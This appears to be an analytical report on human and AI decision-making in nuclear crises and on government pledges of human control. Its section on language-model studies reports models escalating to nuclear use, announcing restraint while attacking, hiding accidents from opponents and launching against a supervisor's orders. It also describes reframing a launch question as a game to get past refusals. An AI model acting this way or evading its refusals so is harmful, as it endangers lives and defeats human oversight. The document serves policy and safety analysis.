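Surveys of the public are useful even if leaders think differently, because leaders care what voters want. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an experiment by Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when they learned that the public favoured it. If half of Americans would support a nuclear strike to save soldiers, a president could not count on public horror as a reason to refuse.

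Treating a citizen's answer as a forecast of what a president would do is riskier. Kertzer compared 162 results from experiments run on both elites and the public. Schwartz and Horowitz report that more than 98% pointed in the same direction for both groups, and almost 90% did not differ in size. But several other studies have found large gaps between elites and citizens in their overall willingness to support nuclear use. A public survey may therefore be a reasonable guide to whether a change in the scenario raises or lowers support, but a poor guide to how many leaders would launch. Even the effect of a change may differ between the groups. In the British study, automation raised the public's estimate of Russian nuclear use by 12 points and that of members of parliament by less than one.

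In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied people closer to the decision, using declassified records of war games played by American officials and officers during the Cold War. The players argued over invented crises in teams, often for days, and were more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than members of the public in later surveys. This fits the archives on Korea and Vietnam, where someone with authority held back from using nuclear weapons each time.

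The comparison is imperfect because the players lived in another period and faced different enemies, some of them backed by the Soviet Union. They also played in front of colleagues and superiors who would remember anyone who seemed reckless, which may explain part of their restraint. But a real president would also decide in front of other people, at least if there were time for a meeting.

### Decisions inside a game

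Unlike questionnaires, war games let researchers watch groups make decisions. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the same crisis many times with 580 players, including military officers, government officials and academics. They varied whether a group had a secret cyber exploit that could disrupt the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether it had been warned that its own system had a similar weakness.

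Many groups that had an exploit used it. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with an exploit also launched a nuclear attack. The theory of pre-emption predicts this behaviour, because an exploit that might stop the enemy from retaliating lowers the expected loss from striking first, and so the threshold for doing it. In the earlier example, cutting that loss from 60 to 30 would lower the threshold from a 60% chance of enemy attack to 30%.

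Groups that knew their own system was weak did not rush to strike before they lost control of their weapons. Schneider and her co-authors concluded that overconfidence in an exploit was the greater danger. But some of the vulnerable groups, fearing they would lose contact with their forces, wanted to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it, the remedy the Soviet Union chose with Perimeter.

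The launch rates are harder to interpret. A player who launches in a game loses nothing, and some launch to see what happens or because the session is about to end. Others hold back because they suspect the organisers are testing their restraint. These motives should affect groups with and without an exploit about equally, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than the launch rate in either group.

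Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt created a virtual-reality exercise, the Nuclear Biscuit, to try to make the pressure feel more real. A participant wearing a headset plays the president. An alarm sounds, officers report incoming missiles, and the participant has about 15 minutes to choose among strike options or do nothing. According to early press accounts, most participants chose to retaliate.

The headset can reproduce noise, hurry and a room full of people waiting for an answer, which a written story cannot. This makes it easier to study Schelling's worry that decisions might depend on who is in the room. But the exercise opens with the missiles already on their way and officers presenting a set of attack plans, so a participant may assume that the task is to choose one. A real president might feel the same, which would make the design realistic, but the experimenter cannot easily tell whether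 participants chose a plan because they believed in retaliation or because they thought the game required it.

The exercise also concerns launch on warning, not deliberate first use, and the participants have no way to check whether the alarm is false.

### Trust in a machine's advice

The best evidence on automation bias in military decisions comes from Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries and asked them to identify aircraft. Participants answered, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. The experiment tested for automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore good advice because it came from a machine.

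Horowitz and Kahn found that how much people relied on a machine's advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to the advice. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on how hard the task was and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

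Many senior officials probably belong to the middle group, since they have attended briefings on AI and used a chatbot but have never tested such a system. A short training course might increase their bias by giving them confidence without much skill. The Patriot crews in 2003 are a real example, since their training had taught them to trust the software.

The results do not transfer directly to nuclear warning. The participants were ordinary adults looking at aircraft, and they faced no consequences for mistakes. High stakes could make a real officer trust a machine more or less. Other research on algorithm aversion suggests that people trust machines less as a decision becomes more important, while Shanahan expects people under stress to trust them more.

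People who learn to trust a program on easier tasks could also trust it too much when it warns of a nuclear attack. If a program identifies aircraft correctly nine times out of ten and a person does so only seven times, it makes sense for the person to defer to it to some extent. But an officer who had learned to trust the program on aircraft might forget that warnings of nuclear attack are rarely real.

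People seem warier of automation when researchers ask about it in general. The British public expected an automated launch system to cause more accidents. In a survey by Onderco and Zutt, cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, a large majority of 85 experts thought that technologies such as AI raised the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. People who hold that opinion can still defer to a program that has just presented a confident answer. Researchers could test how often this would happen in a warning centre by showing serving officers a false alarm like the one Petrov saw, giving half of them an AI assessment that the attack was real, and comparing how many in each group reported an attack to their superiors.

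## Language models playing leaders in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers started putting language models in charge of imaginary countries in 2024. In a study by Rivera and colleagues, described in a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, eight copies of the same model each ran a country. Most of the five models tested escalated unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national-security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers changed with details of the scenario.

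### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against each other. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. The models led two fictional nuclear powers, based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army.

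In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and the action did not have to match, so a model could announce restraint while attacking. Both sides moved at the same time.

Payne adapted the 30 possible actions from Kahn's ladder, and they ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne numbered the actions by severity but hid the numbers from the models. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game.

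Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear step, even just announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the game had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher. Only the model whose action was replaced was told that this was an accident.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
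| Reached a nuclear threat against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Won against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The percentages are out of 14 for each model, because a model's game against itself counts twice. The top row somewhat overstates how often models chose to fire a nuclear weapon, because it includes threats to destroy cities, which rank above tactical use on the ladder even though no weapon is fired. It apparently also includes accidents, since the all-out wars in the third row do. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. In one game it chose a final warning and in another it chose several tactical strikes, and accidents turned both into attacks on cities. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once, on the fourth turn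 of a game.

None of the models chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which started with a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest action any of them took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of their choices.

GPT-5.2 changed the most when a game had a deadline. Without one, it reached the tactical level in one of six plays and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight plays and won six. In one game, a contest for mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

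Payne suspects that OpenAI's training, which rewards answers that human raters consider harmless, made GPT-5.2 reluctant but not unwilling to escalate. He cannot check this from outside the company. He also acknowledges that he did not test deadlines separately from the scenarios. The games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers, while those with deadlines included a threatened coup and an expected nuclear attack, either of which might itself make a model more aggressive. A fairer test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline. Payne says GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the expected-attack scenario that had no enforced deadline, but he does not report how many of these rounds he ran.

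#### The 95% figure

Many news reports reduced the study to one number, 95%. Common Dreams wrote that the models decided to deploy nuclear weapons in 95% of the scenarios, while King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applied the number to signals. Payne's paper gives 95% for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and also for games with tactical nuclear use. HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study* reports nuclear use in 20 of 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals.

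The 95% figure counts every game in which either side reached the tactical level, so it is higher than the rate for individual players, who reached that level in 32 of 42 plays (76%). The rate per decision is much lower still, because games lasted about 16 turns on average and a single strike was enough for a play to count. A model with a 5% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one at least once in 56% of games of that length.

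Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons. In Payne's paper, that figure covers every nuclear step, including signals. For tactical nuclear use and above, Payne gives 18% in the main text and 14% (only 4 of 28 cases) in an appendix.

#### Accidents and predictions

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne privately informed the model each time and prompted it to consider telling its opponent, but no model did. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

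The models mostly predicted each other's moves well but sometimes missed the most important ones. Claude's predictions were close to the opponent's actual move 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. But in 6 to 11% of cases, depending on the model, the opponent did something far more severe than predicted. In one game, GPT-5.2 had threatened harsher action than it took for many turns. Gemini therefore predicted another conventional move, but GPT-5.2 ordered the tactical strikes that an accident turned into all-out war.

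### How the rules encouraged escalation

Payne's scoring of the game makes the absence of concessions less surprising. Territory was a single balance, so one side's gain was the other's loss. A model that conceded while its opponent attacked would lose ground, and the two sides could not both win by settling. The models could not see the numbers behind the rule, but after each turn they saw who had gained.

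The instructions also pushed the models towards fighting. In the alliance scenario, Payne told them that backing down would cause allies to defect. In the regime-survival scenario, he told them that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason but that "all options must be considered". In the expected-attack scenario, he told them that the side that struck first would probably survive, the side that hesitated faced annihilation, and "success requires decisive nuclear action". Gemini chose all-out war in this scenario. A government that believed such a briefing would meet Schelling's condition for pre-emption.

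Given a similar briefing, Claude opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. It wrote that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on bad information could start the war it was trying to prevent. It later escalated and won. The instructions therefore encouraged nuclear use but did not determine it. In the alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 and its copy remained in stalemate for 40 turns, while Claude and Gemini were threatening cities within 16.

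Payne concludes that the taboo against nuclear use is "no impediment" to these models. The games support a narrower conclusion, that the taboo did not stop the models in a contest where escalation was usually an advantage. The destruction of a city lowered a player's score only through lost territory and weaker forces. A person playing by these rules might also have used nuclear weapons, and Payne had no human players for comparison.

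### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested what models recommend when they are not playing for a score. The researchers, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. The model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The other scenarios concerned arms control and whether to build nuclear weapons or stop another state from building them.

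The team created 9,514 prompts by putting different real countries in the role of decision-maker and sometimes adding sentences to increase the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time, giving about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers. Both of those models are Chinese. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. Jensen and colleagues consider this consistent with the nuclear taboo, but worry that software that suggests nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem normal.

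The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. A model's five answers all matched for only 43% of escalation prompts, and for 24% of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this for 42% of prompts and Gemini for 13%. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios but also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency does not make a model cautious.

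The country a model advised affected its choices more than the added sentences did. In otherwise identical situations, models chose a nuclear option an average of 31% of the time when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. This may partly reflect what the models have learned about each country's policy. In a small sample of answers that the team read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its no-first-use pledge. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate of nuclear choices by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

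Multiple-choice questions also exclude some responses that models would choose. When the team offered "none of the above" in a sample of escalation prompts, models chose it 19% of the time. Across all subject areas, they mostly used it to combine the listed options or attach conditions, such as pursuing diplomacy while holding a threat in reserve.

### Asking in Japanese

The language a prompt is written in can change a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a nuclear-armed country, Alpha, on the last move of a ten-round contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or morality. Alpha was losing badly, level with its opponent, or so far ahead that it would win without a nuclear strike. Each model faced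 each situation 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

| Share of runs with a nuclear launch | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, far ahead | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing | 90% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, far ahead | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2, far ahead | 100% | 97% |

GPT-5.2 and three other models launched almost every time in every language. A fifth model, Gemini 3 Flash, launched somewhat less often than the others in English, but not in Japanese.

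Touchent then separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning. Although Alpha was far ahead, Claude Sonnet, given an English prompt, launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Without any instruction about reasoning, the rate was 40%, so adding one sentence telling the model to reason in English more than doubled the launch rate, even though the sentence seemed to have nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

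Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries more of the memory of the atomic bombings. The models wrote about moral costs and millions of lives in Japanese, though the name Hiroshima appeared only once in 8,646 answers. But French also cut Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to 0% when Alpha was far ahead, and Opus's from 90% to 57% when it was losing, which memories of Hiroshima are unlikely to explain. Claude Opus also did the translations, so a change in tone could explain part of the difference, but not the results where the prompt stayed in English.

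### GPT-5.2 in all three studies

GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs, reached the tactical level or higher in 64% of its plays in Payne's tournament, and recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Some of the gap arises because the first two rates count games and the third counts answers. Most of the rest probably comes from the task. Touchent told the model to win and removed every downside of launching, Payne rewarded more severe actions but let the opponent fire back, and Jensen and colleagues asked for a recommendation without setting a goal. A launch rate from any one of these studies therefore doesn't measure the model's general willingness to use nuclear weapons.

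The two later studies also tested newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne did, but did not repeat his tournament. Developers have since replaced many of these models, as Payne expected, so the exact rates may be out of date.

### From a game to a command centre

A model may also treat such a crisis as fiction. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Those models then launched strikes in the game, which is a good reason not to treat a launch in a game as a forecast of what the same model would do with real weapons. But refusals may also be a weak safeguard, since a military planner could describe a real crisis as one of the exercises that armed forces regularly run. Models also rarely refused to answer Jensen and colleagues, who used the names of real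 countries.

Few of these studies compare models with people. *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, a critical blog post, points out that the study by Lamparth and colleagues included 214 human experts while Payne's included none. Touchent's study and the one by Jensen and colleagues also included none. People launch nuclear weapons in war games too, so a high launch rate among models does not by itself show that models are more dangerous than people.

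No state is known to let a language model decide on a nuclear launch, and Payne writes that nobody proposes it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. That would matter a great deal if a model controlled weapons. A model that only gives advice cannot launch a strike against orders, but it can still influence a leader's decision.

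Inconsistent advice is a problem even if a human makes every decision. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time. An officer who asks once may not realise that asking again could produce a different recommendation. An officer who asks five times has a 67% chance of being advised to make a threat at least once, so someone who already favours a threat can keep asking until the model recommends one. Leaders would be better informed if they saw the distribution of answers, but even unanimous answers could depend on the question's wording or language, so a French officer and an American one could ask the same model the same question in their own languages and receive opposite advice.

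The results also bear on using models to predict an enemy's reactions, as Peters proposes for China. In Payne's games, the models usually predicted correctly when opponents kept behaving as before, and predicted worst when an opponent facing defeat suddenly changed course. Leaders would most need warning of such a change, and a model with a good average record could give them false confidence that none was coming.

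## Government promises and rules on human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people should keep control of nuclear weapons or of the decision to use them. The Arms Control Association has collected their statements and lists none from Israel or North Korea. The seven states' promises vary a good deal.

| Government and date | Key wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
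| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Evidence, advice and launch, where "critical" |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution of December 2024 | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |
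| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" | Weapons, against unauthorised use |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions |
| United States, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Evidence, advice and launch |
| Russia, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Nuclear weapons in general |

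The United States and Russia made their 2026 statements in national reports to that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

Informing a decision to use nuclear weapons includes detecting missiles, judging whether a warning is real and choosing which options to show the leader. The American, British and French text of 2022 covers this work if it is "critical". The statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping covers only the decision itself, so software could produce the warning, estimate the enemy's intentions and list the options without breaking that statement.

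A government might even claim that automated launch is compatible with the Biden-Xi statement. Under the later American "dead hand" proposal, it could say that the president made the decision months earlier, when choosing the responses. This defence is much harder to make under the 2022 text, which also covers executing the decision.

The American wording has changed slightly. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for all critical actions. The 2026 report promises one "in all cases" but drops the phrase about critical actions. Read literally, the new wording might require only one officer, anywhere in the warning process. The Arms Control Association treats the new text as the same policy, and the change may only be tidier drafting.

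Russia's statement is the only one in the table that mentions judgement, but it does not identify any particular step. Russia opposes writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define it, while Pakistan uses that phrase. China's concern with "unauthorized actions" does not cover the danger of a leader ordering a launch on bad advice, because such a launch is authorised.

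### What American law requires

Congress put a version of the principle into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Section 1638 makes it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Such actions include a crew turning its keys. A machine that fired the missiles by itself would go against the policy, even if the president had approved the response beforehand.

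That principle applies only after the president has decided, so it does not limit what information or advice the president may get from software beforehand. Section 1638 is also a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban on building or paying for an automated launch system. A new administration could drop a posture review on its own but would need Congress to drop Section 1638. The Arms Control Association's list, last reviewed in July 2026, includes no later American statute on the subject.

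### The General Assembly's resolution

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks those states to explain voluntarily how they put the policies into practice, as far as national security allows. The resolution is not legally binding.

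No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the nine opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarises the reasons several governments gave. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-armed states had done so among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan complained that the resolution did not address either risks beyond command systems or differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose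 about them. RSIS gives no reason for India's abstention.

The complaint about benefits is accurate, because the only benefits the resolution mentions concern disarmament, such as better verification. But a government can believe in other benefits and still accept human control, so the complaint is a weak reason to oppose a principle that government has already endorsed. The scope of the demand is a better explanation. Members demanded human control of whole command systems, while Xi had affirmed it only for the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China could abstain without contradicting him. It was harder for the United States, Britain and France to avoid contradicting themselves, because their 2022 promise is nearly as broad as the demand.

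RSIS suggests that the opponents wanted to avoid expectations that others could later hold them to. An American vote on a broader resolution about military AI supports this reading. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States voted for a similar text in 2024 but opposed the 2025 version. Its delegation warned of "creating a global governance regime" for the technology.

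At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

### One launch tested against the pledges

Suppose that during a crisis satellite data indicate missiles heading for the United States, but a working radar detects none. A program that combines the data wrongly classifies the radar as jammed by the enemy and excludes its readings. The president hears that there is a 91% chance of a real attack, has seven minutes to decide and orders a launch. The crews check the codes and turn their keys.

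In the earlier example of a false alarm during a crisis, the probability of an attack was 91% given one sensor's warning, but it fell to 9% once the evidence included that a second working sensor had detected nothing. A president who would launch at anything above 60% would therefore launch after seeing the filtered evidence but wait after seeing all of it. The program's mistake about the radar thus determines the outcome, even though a person gives the order.

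This launch satisfies the Biden-Xi statement and India's, because a person made the decision. It also satisfies the principle in section 1638, because people carried out the order. It probably satisfies the American promise of 2026 too, if an officer passed the program's estimate to the president. It is unclear whether Pakistan would call the president's control "meaningful". Russia could say that human judgement played the decisive role, since the president was free to refuse.

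The 2022 text is the strictest in this case. Leaving out the radar was surely critical to informing the decision, so a person should have controlled that step. But a government could reply that an officer was supervising the program. Su and colleagues found in 2025 that neither nuclear-armed nor other states had fully spelled out which actions count as critical.

The president can still refuse to launch, and a cautious president might. But he cannot weigh radar evidence he has not heard about unless he asks whether the radars confirm the attack and somebody on the call can see the radars' own data. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams writes more generally that it is unclear what meaningful control is when leaders rely on a machine's assessments or have to use them to keep up.

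Keeping people involved does not guarantee fewer mistakes, since a human warning team could also wrongly dismiss the radar, and a better program might have detected that the satellite was at fault. A more useful rule for this case would require any briefing to include conflicting sensor readings, and would give officers a direct line to each sensor, as they had in 1979 and 1980. This would make briefings longer and more confusing when there is very little time.

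The pledges give officials a reason to reject a design for automated launch, and they make it embarrassing for a government to announce one. They do much less about software that advises the people making launch decisions.

### Checking a promise about software

Outsiders could not tell whether the launch in this example complied with the pledges, because the program and the data it left out would be secret. Inspectors can count missiles, but two bunkers that look identical may run different software, and technicians can change a setting the day after an inspection. Inspectors who read the code might also learn how to fool it.

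Even a fairly good inspection would give limited reassurance. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has a hidden automated launch system, and an inspection would find one half the time. If the inspectors find nothing, its estimate should fall only to about 5%.

Physical arrangements are easier to check. If a state stores its warheads away from its missiles, people have to bring them together before a launch, whatever the software does. But in a crisis, both sides might race to fit their warheads, and whoever finished first would have a reason to strike. Some states may also be moving away from separate storage. Su and colleagues cite an argument that India is preparing to launch on warning, partly by putting its Agni missiles in canisters that allow it to fit the warheads in advance.

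A state that has an automated launch system may deny it to avoid condemnation, or to keep an enemy from attacking the sensors or feeding them false data. Denial removes the deterrent effect, but that may not matter if the system exists mainly to reassure the state's own leaders. A state without such a system may claim to have one, as Khrushchev probably did in 1959, because building one costs far more than claiming to have it.

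Russia has promised a decisive role for human judgement, while Medvedev has publicly invoked the Dead Hand launch system. The promise and the system are compatible if officers in the bunker still make the final decision, but a rival cannot confirm this. It might bomb command posts with conventional weapons, wrongly believing there is no automated system, and set one off. It might also build its own automated system in response to one that Russia does not have.

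### Proposed safeguards and their costs

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of everything that could lead to accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, and wants these reviews to take account of AI. Williams argues that older reviews assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She argues that AI may make both assumptions false. She adds that people who build advanced AI rarely understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand AI.

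A government can begin such a review without a treaty and without revealing its secrets to a rival, so the review gives rivals little reassurance. Reviewers also need wide access to secret systems, and their findings may go out of date when developers update a model. Governments may also decline to pay for repairs, as NORAD's superiors did when it asked for a separate test computer.

#### Limits on AI in warning and advice

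The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists options that followed a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists. The federation would bar AI from launch authority and allow it only narrow, auditable roles in advising leaders. It would first use AI for maintenance, logistics, sorting images and finding weaknesses in computer networks. Officials would need a new review, new tests and new authorisation before moving a tool into a more sensitive role.

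The last rule addresses a weakness of the pledges, because a government could automate most of a decision through small, seemingly harmless changes. It would still be hard to say where support ends and advice begins. A program that sorts satellite images already affects what a president hears, since analysts may never look at the ones it ranks last.

The federation also wants evaluators to test the people and the software together under realistic conditions, including false alarms and attempts at deception. Such tests would show whether officers catch the program's mistakes, which testing the program alone cannot show. But these tests are expensive, and the officers would still know they were in an exercise.

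Strict limits also have a safety drawback. A government that kept AI out of warning systems altogether would lose programs that might catch a faulty chip or a simulated attack shown on a live warning screen. AI companies could set their own limits by refusing launch-related work, but a government might find another supplier.

#### More time to decide

One speaker at the federation's meeting argued that slower decisions can calm a crisis by giving diplomats and officials time to talk. Longer decision times would also make every pledge of human control more meaningful. In the example, the president could have waited until the radar had been checked or the missiles had failed to arrive.

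Some governments have far less time to decide than an American president. In May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues quote an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. No person can deliberate usefully in that time. Pakistan could use AI to react faster, or it could plan to absorb the first explosion and retaliate later, which would require forces and leaders able to survive it.

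Giving up launch on warning would give leaders the most time to decide, but it would risk losing missiles in their silos. Su and colleagues think the danger of basing such a launch on AI might persuade governments to negotiate, but they see states holding on more firmly to the option of launching on warning. Yang Chengjun, a retired Chinese missile officer, said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons landed.

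#### Agreed definitions

Negotiations on non-nuclear autonomous weapons offer a starting point. According to a 2024 UN report, which Su and colleagues summarise, states think a human operator needs enough information about the weapon and the situation, and the ability to exercise judgement, limit the targets and switch the system off. The last requirement would have to change for nuclear missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. But requiring enough information would rule out the launch in the example, which most present pledges would allow.

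A definition of human control would let governments say what counts as breaking a promise. It might also take years to negotiate, force states to reveal how their command systems work, and encourage them to automate whatever the definition left out. Russia's refusal to accept "meaningful human control" suggests that governments would agree more easily on a short list of forbidden actions, such as firing a missile without a crew, than on a general phrase.

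### Talks up to December 2026

In July 2026 the Arms Control Association reported no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice. Its *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) describes little wider nuclear diplomacy. American and Chinese officials last met on the subject in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. They met quietly in 2026, but to discuss American claims that China had resumed nuclear testing. The United States broke off its strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

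The three presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks at Shenzhen in November 2026, but they set out no steps and did not mention AI in their declaration. In remarks released before the meeting, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms control, though one omission is weak evidence of a new policy. Human control would be a fairly easy subject to begin with, because all three governments have already promised some form of it and none would have to give up a warhead. They could start by exchanging lists of the actions they consider critical. Russia had objected to resolution 80/23 because it wanted the nuclear-armed states to discuss the matter first, and this dialogue would allow three of them to do so.
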